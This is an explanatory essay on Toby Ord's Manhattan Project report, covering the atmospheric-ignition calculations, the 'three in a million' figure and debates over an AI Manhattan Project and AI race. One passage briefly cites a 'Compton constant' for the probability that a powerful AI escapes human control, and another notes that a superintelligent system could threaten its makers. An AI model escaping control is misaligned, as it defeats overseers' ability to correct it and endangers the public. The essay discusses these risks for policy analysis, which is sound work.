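Truman's warning to Japan from Potsdam did not mention a new weapon, and it repeated the Allied demand for unconditional surrender. Ord claims this demand existed only because Roosevelt misspoke at a press conference in Casablanca in January 1943. If so, an invasion or a bombing became necessary because of an error that nobody was willing to correct. Roosevelt later said the phrase had just popped into his head, but the records from that month suggest otherwise.

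| January 1943 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7th | Roosevelt tells his chiefs of staff that he will support the "unconditional surrender concept" at Casablanca |
| 20th | Churchill asks his cabinet about announcing the demand to Germany and Japan, and reports that Roosevelt likes the idea |
| 22nd–23rd | Officials draft press conference notes that demand it of Germany, Italy and Japan |
| 24th | Roosevelt announces it, probably with those notes in his hand |

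When a critic showed him this evidence, Ord accepted that it made the matter less clear, but replied that he had followed Rhodes and that Roosevelt and Churchill had both described the remark as accidental. Churchill may have been surprised, because the official communiqué left the phrase out. Still, documents written at the time are better evidence than a story Roosevelt told afterwards. Roosevelt had already chosen the policy, even if he improvised the announcement. Even a slip would not explain why Truman kept the demand two and a half years later.

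### How much could scientists change?

Ord concludes that the scientists had real foresight and some notable successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall". He counts Szilard's secrecy campaign and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal some of the scientists founded, among the successes. But spies passed the scientists' technical work to the Soviets, and that work helped bring on the Cold War.

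Burja and Lerangis draw a harsher lesson: "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough. Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved well.

The bomb's own history is a problem for the strong version. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant had no political power, yet they changed what two governments did. But they were telling those governments about a weapon they wanted or feared an enemy would get, whereas Bohr and Szilard were asking them to give up an advantage. A reader who replied to Langosco made a similar point, that the experts' advice on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, fitted better with what officials already wanted.

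Likewise, most of the scientists on Ord's list of the 16 most influential people are there for speeding up the work, slowing it down or giving away its secrets. Bohr is the only one he includes for a plan to prevent an arms race, and that plan failed. Ord warns that such a list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and who happened to have large effects, so it can't show how much influence a dedicated person should expect to have.

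### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists did decide one very important question themselves. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse. The energy from that fusion might heat more air and make it fuse too, until the reaction spread around the world. The scientists also worried that hydrogen in the oceans could fuse. Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

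Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, worked through the problem and found that igniting the atmosphere was incredibly unlikely. He told the science writer Horgan that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller then asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem more carefully.

German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

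The fullest surviving American analysis is LA-602, a secret paper that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They compared two rates at each temperature, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

The first is the rate at which fusion releases energy. The likely reaction that releases the most energy turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which carry away 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) between them. The physicists assumed that every fusion released this much energy and that nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch. In one version of the calculation, they reduced the rate at lower energies, where electrical repulsion keeps nuclei apart.

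The second is how fast the hot air loses energy. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

The paper's "safety factor" is the rate at which the air loses energy divided by the rate at which it gains energy from fusion. A value above 1 means that the air cools and the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

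No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the margin is only 1.6. The helium nuclei would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so the hot region would need at least that radius to sustain a reaction. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first test bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and at most 1% of its energy could have heated the air in this way, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

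Bethe (1946) gave a separate argument based on stars. Air near an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million. Stars contain the same common elements as air and water, and those elements do not explode there. Even the reaction between hydrogen and carbon, one of the fastest in the sun, would take millions of years to use up the carbon. Bethe treated this as supporting evidence only, because physicists had inferred the temperatures inside stars from theory. He also wanted a detailed check before anyone tested an improved bomb.

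Konopinski and his colleagues were cautious too, mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They wrote that further work was highly desirable because good experimental data were lacking. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 paper had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans.

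Nearly all of this came after July 1945. Before the first test, the scientists had Bethe's estimate and some calculations by Konopinski, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the comparison.

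### Where did "three in a million" come from?

Many retellings put the scientists' estimate of the risk at three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan gives it as "slightly less" than one in three million, about nine times lower. In some versions, the number is the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

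Bethe rejected the number. In 1976 he wrote that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried years later. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first blames Buck and the second blames Compton's own doubts. Either way, the number is not a reliable record of what the physicists calculated. The 1946 paper compares rates of energy gain and loss, which do not yield a probability.

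People nonetheless use the story in arguments about AI. Max Tegmark and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), use "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control, though they call the original story apocryphal and give Compton's limit as 3 in 100,000. In 2026 the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, commenting on an open letter by AI company staff, wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere and tested a bomb anyway. This overstates how worried the physicists still were by 1945. Fermi was joking when he offered bets on the end of the world before the test.

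### Was the check good enough?

Ord credits the scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously but thinks they checked it under poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out outside review. The scientists wanted the bomb to go ahead, which could have biased their reasoning. A handful of people in one country were also deciding for everyone else. He suggests the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and a second group to analyse the problem independently.

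He supports this with the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, in which the US exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites press reports that officials expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen. The designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be that confident.

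The reasoning behind this comes from a paper he wrote with two colleagues. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report states. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument would reduce the problem, because both would have to fail. Bethe's comparison with the stars partly serves as a second argument that the atmosphere would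 not ignite.

Castle Bravo is evidence about P(not A), the chance that skilled physicists overlook something important, but it gives much less information about P(X | not A), the chance that the oversight would be fatal. As an invented example, if there was a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the ignition argument, and one such flaw in a thousand would have meant ignition, the overall risk was one in 100,000. If only one flaw in a million would have meant ignition, the risk was one in 100 million. With more than two billion people alive in 1945, the expected deaths would be over 20,000 in the first case and over 20 in the second.

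The ignition physicists had good reason to favour the lower figure. Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to set an upper limit, so they counted uncertain reactions at or near their maximum, whereas the Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield and counted an uncertain ingredient as zero. An error as large as Castle Bravo's, roughly threefold, would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but only at a temperature no bomb could produce in the air. At a million degrees, it would have made no practical difference.

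However, pessimistic assumptions can't protect against a reaction that nobody thought of. Wiescher and Langanke identify one missing from the 1946 paper, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction posed no danger of ignition, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere.

Castle Bravo is therefore weak evidence that the first test was dangerous. Ord's criticism of how the scientists checked the risk is stronger. Oppenheimer had taken the problem to his superior, Compton, but if Bethe was right, Compton never saw the calculations that settled it. A second group could have written him a short review without breaking secrecy, and the project had three years to produce one.

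## How has the report been received and used in debates about an AI race or an AI Manhattan Project?

Ord's report has received modest attention. Its announcement on an online forum drew three comments, all from an exchange between Ord and one reader about unconditional surrender. The clearest use of the report in later research is in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history.

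Hatz mainly takes from Ord the argument that key ideas leak too fast for a developer to put off its safety work. She presents him as more sceptical about secrecy than Katja Grace, who thought Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success. This overstates Ord's scepticism, since he counts the same campaign among the scientists' achievements. Hatz doesn't use Ord's prerequisite diagram, his cost figures or his account of atmospheric ignition. She also notes that early studies dealt mostly with the 1940s, while newer ones focus more on arms control treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ord's report may have fewer readers as a result.

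Critics often say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare, but Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about what failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. In her view, even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson.

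Ord's leak argument fits this account well. It requires only a valuable secret, a rival who wants it and people willing to pass it on. But if similarities and differences both count in the analogy's favour, it is hard to see what would count against it. Anyone who concludes that a nuclear policy would fail for AI must already know a lot about AI, and the conclusion comes mostly from that knowledge.

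### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for an AI Manhattan Project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He mainly predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might stay private and work for the government as Boeing does.

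Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes the project necessary, because no company can protect its models from Chinese spies without the government's help. He also objects to a chief executive controlling something with so much military power. He argues that a government with a clear lead could delay a training run to check that the system was safe, which competing companies might not dare to do. Once ahead, the US and its allies could also stop other states from building dangerous systems. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

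Aschenbrenner uses the bomb's history to explain why the government will act late and then all at once. His account covers Szilard's ignored warnings, the slow Uranium Committee and the neglected British report. Ord tells the same story, but Aschenbrenner doesn't mention him in that account.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

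### How much faster would AI develop?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that such a project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. This is 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and the existing trend would reach it about two years later. The estimate assumes that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips and spend a share of GDP comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

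One of their two calculations starts from $244 billion a year for three years:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and 100 days of training is 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles their output. The other calculation, based on projected Nvidia chip sales, gives 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

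The $244 billion figure is based on the Apollo program's share of GDP. The Manhattan Project took only half that share at its peak, so an AI project of the same relative size would allow a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch's earlier work assumed that training runs grow fourfold each year, so halving the size of a run sets it back by about six months. An AI project on the Manhattan Project's scale would therefore gain roughly a year and a half. Berg and Ho think that pooling the chips would gain about a year even without extra money.

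Their estimate assumes strong political support and leaves out the time developers spend on test runs. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips. The estimate covers only computing power, which is one contributor to progress in AI. It measures the gain against the American trend, so it doesn't show how far ahead of China the US would be, especially if China responded with its own project.

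### The case against

The argument for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous.

If the prize is that large, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres that it hopes won't start a full war. An American project could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't know about it, didn't understand what was at stake, or thought they could win. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and would give the few people in charge enormous power at home if they kept control.

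Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. As an invented example, suppose a state scores 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other side races. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back then scores 3*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that make each side more confident in the other could prevent a race. But if racing alone scored 4, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better at any value of *p* and reassurance would not help.

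A lot depends on whether a government would rather win alone than see both sides hold back. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government might still prefer to win if it thought it could control the system and that nobody would dare attack it. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. This seems doubtful, because companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that run their commercial products.

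*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also relies on the threat of attack. As Hatz explains, they adapt the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state could damage the others' AI infrastructure, and this threat might deter any of them from trying to dominate. On this view, a national project would be likely to provoke sabotage by other states.

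The bomb's history only partly supports this. The Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy water supply, but they were already at war with Germany. The Soviets learned about the American programme early and responded by spying on it and building their own bomb. The US did not attack Soviet nuclear sites during the four years when it alone had the bomb.

That history also poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then stop others from catching up. In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude in a 2025 study, which Hatz reviews, that the Soviets rejected it because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

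*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety measures for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

### Is the Manhattan Project the wrong comparison?

Hatz answers critics including Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, who criticised the analogy in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024. In her summary, they object that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that groups outside government do much of the AI research.

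Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds one useful parallel in the comparison, the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that harms millions of people. Unlike a launch, a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the government's chain of command to replace the companies'. For nuclear weapons, that chain ends with one person, the president, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power for this reason. Aschenbrenner would answer that courts, elected bodies and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain a president, and that companies have nothing comparable. But those checks need time and information, and a rushed, secret project would allow little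 of either.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) wrote a *Financial Times* column that was published in Arabic under a title meaning "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". He thinks the biggest difference between the two is economic. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and technology companies paid for it from their own cash before turning to Wall Street. AI's leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe, others suspect they want rules that would protect their companies.

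Tooze adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that fears for humanity's survival came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He is right about the weapons, but a few physicists already worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Tooze doesn't mention Ord, but his main point agrees with Ord's expectation that companies would play a larger part this time. That point doesn't settle whether a national project is a good idea, because Aschenbrenner also starts from the fact that private companies are in charge and treats it as the problem to solve.

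### What the US government has done

American officials often invoke the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But none of the government's main AI initiatives so far resembles the programme the commission recommended.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the White House linked it to the Manhattan Project. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes it as a programme to use AI in science, involving 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to CIO Dive, Wright is responsible for bringing the department's supercomputers and datasets into a shared AI platform. The programme's stated goals include faster discoveries and a better return on public research money.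 Its aim is to apply AI rather than to build AGI before China does, and it doesn't require AI companies to merge or hand over their chips.

In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order creating a voluntary system for the government to review the most advanced models. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, call this a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. The order gives central roles to the Treasury and the National Security Agency. It moves the security services closer to the AI companies, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but leaves the companies in charge of their work.

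On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". His post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), tasks it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead. The director of national intelligence leads the force, which will consult AI companies, religious organisations and consumers, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four.

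From its announcement, the Super Intelligence Force looks like a coordinating committee. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier executive order told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is a simpler explanation for the name than a plan to build superintelligence.

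### How the proposals compare with Ord's evidence

Advocates of a national project often talk as if AI were short of money. The table compares spending on the bomb and on Apollo with Berg and Ho's projection for AI. The conversions use a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which is implied by Berg and Ho's figures.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
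| US atomic programme, entire cost | 0.75% of one year's GDP | $229 billion |
| NASA, peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| AI hardware in the US, projected yearly average to 2027 | 0.75% | $230 billion |

As a share of GDP, annual US spending on AI hardware would, on this projection, be nearly twice the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year and would match the project's total. The comparison is rough because the AI figure is a forecast from mid-2025 and covers many competing companies that use their chips to serve customers as well as to train models.

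No country could build the bomb without major political commitment, which raised American spending more than a hundredfold. AI companies have reached a similar scale without that commitment. No government could repeat the jump, because a hundredfold increase from the companies' $230 billion a year would be $23 trillion, about three quarters of US GDP. A national project would mostly change who controls the chips and the researchers.

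Ord has some evidence for pooling the leading AI companies' efforts. He thinks it very unlikely that the US could have built a bomb during the war without the British programme, and he suggests that similar mergers could help in future races. But the British team at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who gave the implosion design to the Soviets. The British were also useful partly because they had worked separately, so each team could catch the other's mistakes about neutrons and graphite. If every leading AI company joined one project, fewer outsiders would be left to catch such mistakes.

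Ord's evidence weakens Aschenbrenner's case on security. Los Alamos was a secret government laboratory in wartime, and its main ideas still reached the Soviets. A national AI project would probably be more secure than AI companies are now, but that would not guarantee a lead long enough to leave time for safety work. According to AI Frontiers, protecting a model's weights would require unprecedented security.

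The project would also be very hard to hide. Berg and Ho estimate that its chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. If their training run took place at one site, satellites would almost certainly detect it. Ord thinks that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme, so even the Manhattan Project was not completely hidden. The leaders of an AI project on that scale would have to assume that rivals knew about it, which makes Katzke and Futerman's warning about pre-emptive attacks harder to dismiss.

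Events have largely gone against Ord's hope that new technologies would avoid the bomb's arms-race dynamic. The US government says on its website that "America is in a race" for super intelligence and that it intends to win, and a congressional commission has asked for a crash programme. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed still reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it has many civilian uses, though several see arms-race dynamics in military AI.

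Ord was right to expect more companies and fewer national programmes, but governments are still in the race. According to the same website, whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will gain economic and security rewards, which equates the companies' success with the country's.
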